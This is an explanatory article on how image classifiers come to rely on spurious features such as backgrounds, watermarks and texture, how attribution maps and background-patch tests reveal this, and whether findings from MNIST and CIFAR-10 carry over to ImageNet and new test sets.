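# Spurious features and failing explanations in image classifiers, from MNIST to ImageNet

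## Basic ideas about image classifiers, spurious features and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program that uses a picture's pixel values to assign it to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cow" or "camel". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They often pick up cues that only accompany the object in those examples, such as the grass under a cow or a watermark in the corner of a photograph. Attribution methods, which mark the pixels behind a particular prediction, are one of the main tools for detecting this. But researchers developed or tested many of these methods on small images of things like digits and clothes, and the results may not carry over to large photographs or medical scans.

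### Classifiers, logits and test sets

A classifier receives a grey image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel, and a colour image as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The standard way to turn logits into probabilities is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the only classes are "cow", with a logit of 3, and "camel", with a logit of 1, the probability of "cow" is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 0.88.

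Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce its average error on a training set. This procedure doesn't specify which properties of the images the network should use. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set of images they kept out of training. They usually make both sets by splitting one collection at random.

### Five datasets

Five datasets recur in this field.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Input size | Values per image |
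|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey | 10 | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags, grey | 10 | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| SVHN | House-number digits from street photographs, colour | 10 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of animals and vehicles, colour | 10 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet (competition version) | Photographs of animals, plants and objects, colour | 1,000 | usually 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |

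MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, small enough for researchers to try out ideas quickly, which helps explain why it stayed popular long after it stopped being difficult. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, noted that classifiers had passed 99.7% accuracy on it and offered a harder replacement in the same format. They took product pictures from the online shop Zalando, trimmed the margins, shrank the longest side to 28 pixels and centred the item on a plain canvas, so the images contain almost nothing except the item. They left out white products, which stood out too little from the light background.

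SVHN (Street View House Numbers) also contains the ten digits, but takes them from photographs. In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) described reading these digits as a far harder problem than reading handwriting. The MLDatasets documentation page, *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*, notes the variety of orientations and backgrounds. SVHN has 73,257 training digits and 26,032 test digits. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10, in classes such as "airplane" and "truck".

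ImageNet has more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories, though most experiments use the 1,000 classes from its annual competition. The photographs vary in size, and developers commonly crop or shrink them to 224 by 224 pixels. An input of that size has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image and 192 times as many as an MNIST digit.

Larger images are not necessarily richer. An MNIST digit enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels would still be one digit on an empty background. Here, a simple dataset has small images with one centred object or little background, as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST do. A richer dataset, such as ImageNet, has larger images with varied objects, positions and surroundings. CIFAR-10 and SVHN fall in between, since their images are tiny but have real backgrounds.

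### Spurious and core features

A spurious feature is a property of images that predicts the label in a dataset but does not belong to the thing the label names. A core feature does belong to it, like the beak of a bird. For telling cows from camels, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) counts face, shape and body colour among the features of interest and background colour as spurious. In a picture of a brown camel on brown sand, the brown of the hide is therefore a core feature and the brown of the sand is a spurious one.

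Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the lake behind a duck is a spurious feature. If the task were to classify the scenes in Places, the lake would be what the classifier should recognize.

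Sometimes the list of labels alone determines which parts of an image count as relevant. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a tench, a freshwater fish. ImageNet has classes for "tench" and "scuba diver" but none for "angler" or "person", so only the fish pixels count as relevant. The photographer would probably have described the picture differently.

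Statisticians define a spurious correlation more strictly, as one that is not causal. Machine-learning researchers rarely use this definition. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found causal definitions in only 12. Far more often, papers called a correlation spurious because it would fail to generalise to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80) or was something a human would not use (53). A paper could fall into more than one of these categories.

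The criteria for spuriousness can conflict. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) treats a correlation as spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Flowers often appear with insects in ImageNet. They are not part of an insect, so they are spurious by the definition above, but the association may well hold in future photographs. Conversely, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists texture with backgrounds and secondary objects among the "non-essential" features, although the texture of a cow's hide is surely part of the cow. Saying that a classifier relies on a spurious feature therefore means both that the feature affects the prediction, which experiments can test, and that it should not, which is a judgement about the task.

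### Cows, camels and the worst group

The standard illustration of spurious features began with *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial tagging service on a few photographs. For cows in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow at the seaside, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "no person", but not "cow". This evidence was only anecdotal. Arjovsky and colleagues later added camels in a thought experiment, in which a network learns to call green landscapes cows and beige landscapes camels.

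Suppose a dataset has 500 images of cows and 500 of camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A classifier that uses only the ground, labelling grass as cow and sand as camel, is right on 95% of these images. Another classifier uses only the animal and is right 92% of the time, whatever the ground.

| Group | Images | Correct, using the ground | Correct, using the animal |
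|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| All images | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |

Each of the four rows of animals is a group, a set of images that share a label and the presence or absence of a spurious feature. Average accuracy weights the accuracy on each group by the group's share of the images. For the classifier that uses the ground, it is 0.475 × 1 + 0.025 × 0 + 0.475 × 1 + 0.025 × 0 = 0.95. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. It is 0% for the classifier that uses the ground and 92% for the one that uses the animal.

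An ordinary test set will not reveal this. If developers draw it from the same collection, about 95% of its cows will also stand on grass, and the classifier that has learned nothing about animals will score three points higher than the other. On a test set with half of each species on each ground, it would score 50%, the same as guessing. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute this problem to shuffling data before splitting it. Their example is MNIST, whose makers mixed the digits so that the training and test sets would contain similar sets of writers. Mixing makes the benchmark tidy but discards information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next. Similarly, an unshuffled collection of animal images might show cows on grass 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, which would hint that grass is not part of being a cow.

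*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* provides a real counterpart to the example. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. A standard ResNet50 reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in its worst group. The network must have made some use of the birds, since 60.0% is far above 0%, but the average doesn't show how much lower its accuracy was in that group.

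A random test set may contain too few images from a rare group to measure accuracy on that group reliably. For example, a random set of 200 cows and camels would include about five cows on sand, so one lucky guess would raise the accuracy in that group by 20 points. Sagawa and colleagues therefore put equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and water in their test set. To report average accuracy, they weighted each group by its share of the training data.

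Worst-group accuracy is still a standard measure, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that it depends on which images make up the minority group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of that group shifted. The second, more basic weakness is that someone has to know which feature to suspect before they can sort the images into groups.

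### What an attribution map adds

An attribution map is a picture of scores that indicate how much each pixel or region of an image contributed to one prediction. If the map for a cow in a meadow has high scores on the meadow and low scores on the cow, a person can see that the classifier relied on the background, even if they had not suspected this and have no photographs of cows on sand to test it with.

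In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a classifier to recognise smiles in photographs with a watermark in the corner. The watermark was usually bolder when the person smiled. Some of the attribution maps for smiling faces highlighted the watermark strongly and the mouth hardly at all. Earlier researchers had found in much the same way that a classifier was recognising horses by a copyright tag.

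This assumes that the map is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model uses. If the map for the classifier that uses only the ground outlined the cow, it would look sensible but be worse than no map, because it would lead people to think the classifier uses the cow.

### Three meanings of "does it transfer?"

The question "Do results on MNIST transfer to ImageNet?" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one of them may be of little use for judging the others.

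Testing whether a trained classifier works on other images makes sense only if the classes stay the same. An MNIST classifier, for example, has no output for "cow". Beery and colleagues trained a network on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on the same kinds of animals. Its error was 19.06% at locations it had seen in training and 41.04% at new ones. Each camera always faces the same scene, but the scenery around the animals cannot fully explain the gap. When the researchers cropped the pictures to a box around the animal, the error still rose from 8.14% at familiar locations to 19.56% at new ones, a larger increase in relative terms.

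It can also mean whether a ranking of methods holds when researchers retrain each method on another dataset. Xiao and colleagues ran the same list of classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which share a format and differ only in what the pictures show. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, ranked first on both, but the order lower down could change. One support vector machine with an ill-suited setting beat a shallow decision tree on digits, by 89.8% to 87.3%, but lost to it on clothes, by 67.8% to 79.8%. Rankings of attribution methods and of remedies for spurious features may also change between datasets.

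Finally, it can mean whether a method for finding out what a classifier uses works on rich images as well as simple ones. Delzer and Bender examined a technique that sorts large numbers of attribution maps into clusters of similar ones. On a version of MNIST in which half of the zeros were red, the maps for zeros fell into two distinct clusters, one for images that the classifier recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. The technique worked less well when the features were more complex or the smallest groups had very few images. If it fails on a richer dataset, the richness of the images may therefore not be the cause.

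## How classifiers come to rely on spurious features

During training, a spurious feature can reduce a network's average error as much as a core feature can. Which one the network uses depends partly on how often each predicts the label and partly on how easy each is to learn. In pictures of cows, for example, grass may be easier to learn than the cow because it looks much the same in every picture, while a cow may stand sideways, lie down or face the camera.

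A feature that the network learns early can also slow the learning of others. In the cows and camels example, suppose a very simple classifier adds up two numbers, one for the ground and one for the animal, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. Under the usual measure of error, the amount by which an image changes either weight during training is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier currently assigns to the correct class. Before training, p is about 0.5. If the classifier learns the ground first and assigns 0.98 to the correct class on the 950 images with the usual pairing of animal and ground, 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.02 for those images. Each of them then changes both weights only a twenty-fifth as much as before, even though the classifier has learned nothing about animals yet.

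The 50 exceptions, such as cows on sand, still have more influence on training than the other 950 images. The classifier assigns a probability of only 0.02 to their correct class, so their errors add up to 50 × 0.98 = 49, compared with 950 × 0.02 = 19 for the others. This should make the classifier rely more on the animal. But a large network can also reduce its error on the 50 images by memorising them, which does not help with new pictures of cows on sand. If there are no exceptions, very little in training makes the network rely on the animal.

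### Digits joined to photographs

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn easy features in preference to harder ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature as easier if a decision boundary based on it alone needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible. One piece is enough when all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, but the boundary needs four when the two classes alternate in five bands along a line.

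In their best-known experiment, they placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph to make a single picture of 64 by 32 pixels. Every picture in one class had a zero above a car, and every picture in the other had a one above a truck. A network could therefore classify the pictures perfectly from the digit alone, or almost perfectly from the vehicle alone. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

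They then trained four kinds of network on the joined pictures, and all four reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half the networks used, the researchers scrambled one half at a time in the test pictures. First they replaced each digit with a random one, regardless of class, and left the photograph alone. The logits of the two classes became randomly mixed, and the networks did no better than guessing. When the researchers scrambled the photographs instead, the logits hardly changed. The networks had learned to tell zero from one without using the vehicles.

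A further test by Shah and colleagues supported the same conclusion. They looked for a single small pattern that would make one of the networks fail when added to any picture. In the pattern they found, 99.3% of the strength was in the digit's pixels.

Networks can rely on an easy feature even when other features predict the label better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* also includes an experiment with artificial data in which the easy feature was right only 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 features predicted the label perfectly, but the classes alternated across seven bands of its values. Small networks trained on those 49 features alone reached 100% accuracy on test data. When the researchers added the easy feature, test accuracy fell to between 94% and 95%, and scrambling that feature reduced it to 50%. Accuracy on the training data was between 98% and 99.9%,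 so the networks must have fitted most of the training examples where the easy feature was wrong, but in a way that did not generalize to new data.

The joined pictures also had only two classes, and zero and one are about the easiest digits to tell apart. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes a version with all ten digits, each paired with one CIFAR-10 class during training, with the pairings shuffled at test time. The network again relied mainly on the digits. But natural datasets rarely contain a spurious feature as clean as a digit in a fixed place, so the experiments show how strong simplicity bias can be but don't measure how strong it is in ordinary photographs.

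Medical images sometimes come close to this situation. Delzer and Bender mention a pneumonia classifier that relied on the markers each hospital left on its chest X-rays. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, and a marker is much easier to recognise than a diseased lung.

### Confident predictions from a few pixels

A person could point to digits, grass or hospital markers in an image. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) argued in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that classifiers can also rely on scattered pixels that mean nothing to people. They use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image with nothing a person would recognise as relevant.

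Their main tool is the sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence in its prediction at or above a chosen threshold when every other pixel is masked. If f(x) is the probability that the network assigns to its predicted class for image x, and x_S is the image with everything outside the set S masked, then S must satisfy f(x_S) ≥ τ. The researchers set τ to 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.9 for ImageNet, and replaced masked pixels with the average value over all images.

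They found such sets by backward selection:

1. Start with the full image and try masking each pixel in turn.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss reduces the confidence least.
3. Repeat with the remaining pixels until all of them are masked, and keep a record of the order.
4. Put pixels back in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the full procedure takes about 525,000 runs of the network. An ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels would need about 4 billion. So for ImageNet, the researchers used the network's gradient, which estimates every pixel's importance in a single pass, and masked 100 pixels at a time.

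On CIFAR-10, the sufficient subsets contained between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image on average, or about 25 pixels. When Carter and colleagues corrected their two ResNets for overconfidence, a common problem in neural networks, the averages rose only to 2.9% and 3.5%, so overconfidence does not seem to be the main reason the subsets are so small. On ImageNet, the average was 9.1%, and many of the pixels lay near the border of the picture. For a pizza, the pixels traced the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

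The researchers next tested whether these pixels carry information that holds across the dataset. They kept the last 5% of pixels to survive backward selection in every CIFAR-10 image, and the last 10% in every ImageNet image. They set the rest to zero and trained new networks on the resulting images. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen pixels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

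| Network | Dataset | Pixels kept | Full images | Selected pixels, original network | Selected pixels, new network | Random pixels, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | 10% | 77.2 | 73.9 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
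| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 10% | 76.1 | 45.1 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

Networks classified CIFAR-10 images about as accurately from 51 selected pixels as from the whole image. Carter and colleagues concluded that the dataset itself contains sparse patterns that predict the labels but mean nothing to people.

### Does the choice of pixels give the label away?

Another possible explanation is that the selected pixels encode the original network's prediction, through their values or merely through the shape of the mask. Backward selection works on the class that the original network predicted from the full image. The researchers used this prediction instead of the true label to avoid adding information about the true class of misclassified images. But the prediction is right about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10, so a new network that learns to recover it from the selected pixels can also score about 95%.

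A network trained on pixels that another network selected may be recovering that network's answers, and some of Carter and colleagues' results fit this explanation. ResNet20 networks trained on pixels selected with a ResNet18 reached 94.9% accuracy, although a ResNet20 reaches only 92.5% on full images. ResNet18 networks trained on pixels selected with a ResNet20 reached 92.5%, below the 95.2% that a ResNet18 reaches on full images. In both cases, the new network performed about as well as the network used to select the pixels. Carter and colleagues took these results as evidence that the pixels contain valid signals for any architecture, but the results fit the first explanation at least as well.

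Random pixels avoid this problem because their positions don't depend on the image. With 51 random pixels, networks classified 50% to 54% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about five times the accuracy of random guessing. So a few random pixels carry a good deal of information about the label, but far less than you might conclude from the 95%.

The ImageNet results are harder to attribute to overinterpretation. Selecting pixels raised Inception v3's accuracy by only about seven points, from 64.5% with random pixels to 71.4%. A tenth of a 299-by-299 picture is also 8,940 pixels, almost nine times as many as in a whole CIFAR-10 image. When spread evenly, those pixels make a coarse version of the picture, from which a network could recognise the object itself.

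One ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but other networks did much worse on the same subsets. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting point, reached 25.8%, a VGG16 reached 27.5% and a ResNet20 reached 29.2%. The masking itself may have lowered their accuracy, since none of them had trained on masked images, but neither had the first ResNet18. The subsets therefore seem to reflect one particular network more than a cue that all networks learn from CIFAR-10, as they might learn a watermark.

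Carter and colleagues also asked four people to classify 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, with at least half of the pixels masked. The networks had classified all of the full images correctly with at least 99% confidence. The participants had no practice images and saw the versions with the fewest pixels first. Their average accuracy was 19.2% with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. People score about 94% on unmasked CIFAR-10 images.

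The four participants, a small sample, scored 19.2%, slightly below the 26% to 29% scored by networks that had no part in selecting the pixels. This comparison is fairer than one with the networks that scored about 95%, because backward selection had chosen the pixels to suit those networks.

### Blank patches of background

In a simpler test for spurious features, which needs no selection by a network, researchers cut a small piece of background from the same place in every image, train a new classifier on the pieces alone and check whether it can predict the labels. Shamir (2008) did this with face datasets and identified people with accuracy well above chance from patches that contained no face, hair or clothes. Dhar and Shamir (2021), in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets*, extended the test to medical images and to convolutional networks, then the standard kind of image classifier.

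*Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) reports some of the 2021 figures and adds new ones for two object datasets. All the patches are 20 by 20 pixels.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy from patches | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Faces B | Faces under controlled lighting | 87.8% | 3.6% |
| Kvasir | Endoscopy images | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| COIL-20 | 20 objects on a turntable | about 28% | 5% |
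| Imagenette | Ten ImageNet classes | about 17% | 10% |

The likely cause is how the images were collected. For COIL-20, each object sat on a turntable while a fixed camera photographed it every five degrees. Small differences in lighting or sensor noise between sessions can then identify the object, and a random split puts pictures from the same session in both the training and the test set. ImageNet pictures come from many photographers, so two pictures of the same class rarely share a session. The small advantage over chance on Imagenette may instead come from the scene itself, since a corner of an outdoor photograph can contain sky or water.

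Plain backgrounds therefore don't protect against spurious features. They remove scenery, but the pictures were often all taken with the same equipment, which leaves its own traces. Erukude and colleagues found the effect much stronger in these controlled datasets than in collections from the web.

Researchers continue to find datasets in which the background helps predict the class. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested four network architectures on eight agricultural datasets, using patches from five positions in the images. Patches that were mostly background gave above-chance accuracy on six of the datasets, by a large margin on four of them.

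However, the result depends on the chance level used for comparison. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) reports that VGG16 detected breast cancer with about 73.08% accuracy from patches of ultrasound scans in the BreastMNIST dataset, and compares this with a chance level of 50%. But 570 of the 780 scans (73.08%) are normal or benign, so a network that always answered "not malignant" would get the same score. VGG16 had this score at every patch position except the centre, so it had probably learned nothing from the patches.

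### Scenes behind ImageNet objects

In ImageNet, the background is more often a recognisable place. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much classifiers use it in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle", to form ImageNet-9. They then separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them.

Networks trained only on backgrounds correctly classified about 40% to 50% of test images, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the size of the area where the object used to be. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on images with the object removed.

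Their main measure avoids this problem by keeping the object in the picture. They pasted each object onto a background from another image of the same class, then onto one from a random class, and compared accuracy. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so rough edges should affect them equally. With random backgrounds, accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower for networks trained on the full 1,000 ImageNet classes and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained on the nine broad classes.

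The researchers tried to find out why the networks trained on all of ImageNet depended less on backgrounds. One idea was that telling apart similar classes, such as dog breeds, forces a network to use features of the animal. But training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones shrank the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Adding more training images of the same classes made no noticeable difference, and the researchers left the question open.

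Some backgrounds also have a much worse effect than the average. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network predict the background's class. More accurate networks were generally less sensitive to a change of background, but they were also better at predicting the class from the background alone.

These networks are now old, but *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) found the same dependence in 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures. The researchers removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the gaps with software that generates a plausible background. Six representative models still predicted the missing object's class correctly 13.3% of the time on average, out of 1,000 possible classes. This figure may be somewhat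 too high, because such software might, for instance, fill a gap on a flower with an insect. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues had avoided it for that reason. Bersch and colleagues had people supervise the filling, which should reduce the risk.

They also pasted objects onto progressively less related backgrounds. To measure how related two classes are, they compared the weights that ten trained classifiers use to compute the logits of those classes. The distance between two classes is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, rescaled and then averaged over the classifiers. Accuracy fell in all 35 models, including CLIP, by about 9 to 19 points from the most to the least related backgrounds.

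The steady decline appeared with distances taken from image classifiers, but distances based on a dictionary of word meanings gave a differently shaped curve. Accuracy also rose for a minority of backgrounds as the object became less related to the background. These were more often rooms and other human settings than nature scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations about what is in them.

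Background was still the weaker source of information. Accuracy on objects shown against plain black, white or noisy backgrounds was only 12 to 16 points below that on the original photographs. In the joined pictures of Shah and colleagues, by contrast, the networks used one half and ignored the other. An ImageNet background predicts the class only some of the time, and it is not always easier to recognise than the object.

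### Texture and shape

Large photographs also show surface texture in detail. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and four networks, and counted how often the answers matched the shape and how often they matched the texture.

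| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages leave out answers that matched neither, which were common because the artificial pictures were often hard to recognise. The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the table does not describe current models.

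The preference for texture came largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which kept the shapes but made the textures useless for predicting the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary ImageNet. They also tested a network that could combine information only within windows of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to take in the outline of most objects. Its top five answers included the correct class 70.0% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% of the time on the repainted version. Ordinary ImageNet photographs contain so much local detail that a network can classify many of them correctly without learning shapes.

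Texture is usually a core feature, but a network that relies on it can still fail when the surface looks different, as in a drawing. This reliance is also hard to detect with an attribution map, because high scores all over a cat look reassuring whether the network used the cat's outline or its fur.

If a map highlights the bamboo around a panda, most people will understand what went wrong. But if a classifier identifies a face by faint sensor noise in a corner, or a CIFAR-10 ship by 25 scattered pixels, a faithful map would mark a corner that looks empty or a few scattered dots, and a person could easily mistake the map for a faulty explanation.

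## Whether classifiers and remedies tested on simple datasets work on richer ones

Researchers can discover that a classifier relies on the wrong features by examining an attribution map, or by testing the classifier on images from a different source and measuring how far its accuracy falls. The second method requires both sets of images to have the same classes, which limits how much richer the new images can be than the original ones.

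A classifier trained on MNIST can also be tested on USPS, a collection of small grey digits from American mail, and on SVHN, because all three datasets have the same ten classes. Accuracy usually drops on both, and much further on SVHN, but MNIST and SVHN differ in so many ways that the drop alone doesn't show which difference caused it.

MNIST can also be poor preparation for learning from photographs. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting parameters. A ResNet18 reached 83.44% accuracy from random parameters. Pretraining on MNIST lowered this by 0.97 points, while pretraining on ImageNet raised it by 2.40. Pretraining on ImageNet and then MNIST gave 84.04%, so the MNIST step removed most of the benefit of ImageNet. But LeNet, a much smaller and older network, gained 1.84 points from pretraining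 on MNIST.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A more controlled test is to collect new images in the same way as the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, drew new images from Tiny Images, the collection of 80 million small pictures from which CIFAR-10 came. They worked out which search keywords had been used to find the CIFAR-10 images and matched those keywords in the same proportions. One researcher selected the pictures following the original instructions, another checked them, and they removed near-duplicates. The new dataset, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images.

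The same team then made ImageNetV2, described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). It has 10,000 photographs from Flickr, ImageNet's original source, uploaded around the same time as those in ImageNet. As with ImageNet, paid online workers checked whether each photograph showed its class.

Every classifier did worse on the new images. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of the classifiers, including two older methods that are not neural networks (random features and Fisher vectors). The last column is the error rate on the new images divided by the error rate on the old ones.

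| Classifier | Dataset | Old images | New images | Drop in points | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 1.5 |
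| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| Fisher vectors | ImageNet | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 1.2 |

Recht and colleagues found no clear sign that classifiers trained on ImageNet cope better with new images than those trained on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has about 24 times as many training pictures and a much wider variety of scenes. The best ImageNet classifier lost 10.7 percentage points of accuracy on new images and the best CIFAR-10 classifier lost only 2.9, but the CIFAR-10 classifier's errors grew by a larger proportion. The drop on ImageNet was equal to about five years of progress at the time.

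One suspect was overfitting to the test sets. Developers had compared their classifiers on the same test images for almost a decade, and might have ended up with designs that happened to suit those images. In that case, the most recent classifiers should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. In fact they gained more. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies closely followed the line

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%,

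and on ImageNet the line had a slope of 1.11. Each point of improvement on the old CIFAR-10 test set therefore went with about 1.7 points on the new one.

The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder for classifiers, and an experiment with ImageNet showed how easily this could happen. They recorded each candidate photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class, and then built three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool. Accuracy was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when the new photographs matched the original images' selection frequencies. It was 3.2 points lower with photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher with the most frequently picked photographs.

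Selection frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. The matched set had a slightly higher average frequency than the original images, 0.73 compared with 0.71, and was still much harder for classifiers. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, by contrast, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones, even on those that were hardest for classifiers.

CINIC-10 is a bigger step away from CIFAR-10. In *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) combined the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 from ImageNet, which they sorted into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. The ImageNet pictures are noisier and often less neatly centred, and some are mislabelled, such as cows and goats in the "deer" class. CINIC-10 therefore tests whether a classifier can handle pictures from a richer source, but shrinking them has removed most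 of their detail.

### Why classifiers keep their order

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, took 949 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the ImageNet pictures in CINIC-10. A classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicted its accuracy on the new pictures almost perfectly. A line fitted to the two accuracies had an R² of 0.991, where 1 would mean that every classifier lay exactly on the line. The R² was 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.996 for ImageNetV2. Changing the network size, training time or number of training images moved a classifier along the line but hardly ever off it.

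The fit is best if both accuracies are first converted with the probit function, Φ⁻¹. This is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, and it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of why a line might appear on this scale:

1. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ).
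2. In each test set, the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. Averaged over the test set, the accuracy is Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)), so its probit is (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).
4. This is a straight-line function of s for any test set, so the probits of the accuracies on two test sets are also straight-line functions of each other.

Suppose the new images are harder on average but equally varied, and the shift lowers every probit by 0.5. A classifier with 98% accuracy on the old images has a probit of 2.05, which falls to 1.55, or 94% accuracy. A classifier with 80% accuracy falls to 63%. The better classifier loses 4 points and the worse one loses 17, although both probits fell by the same amount. The steep line for CIFAR-10 therefore does not prove that better classifiers had learned more reliable features.

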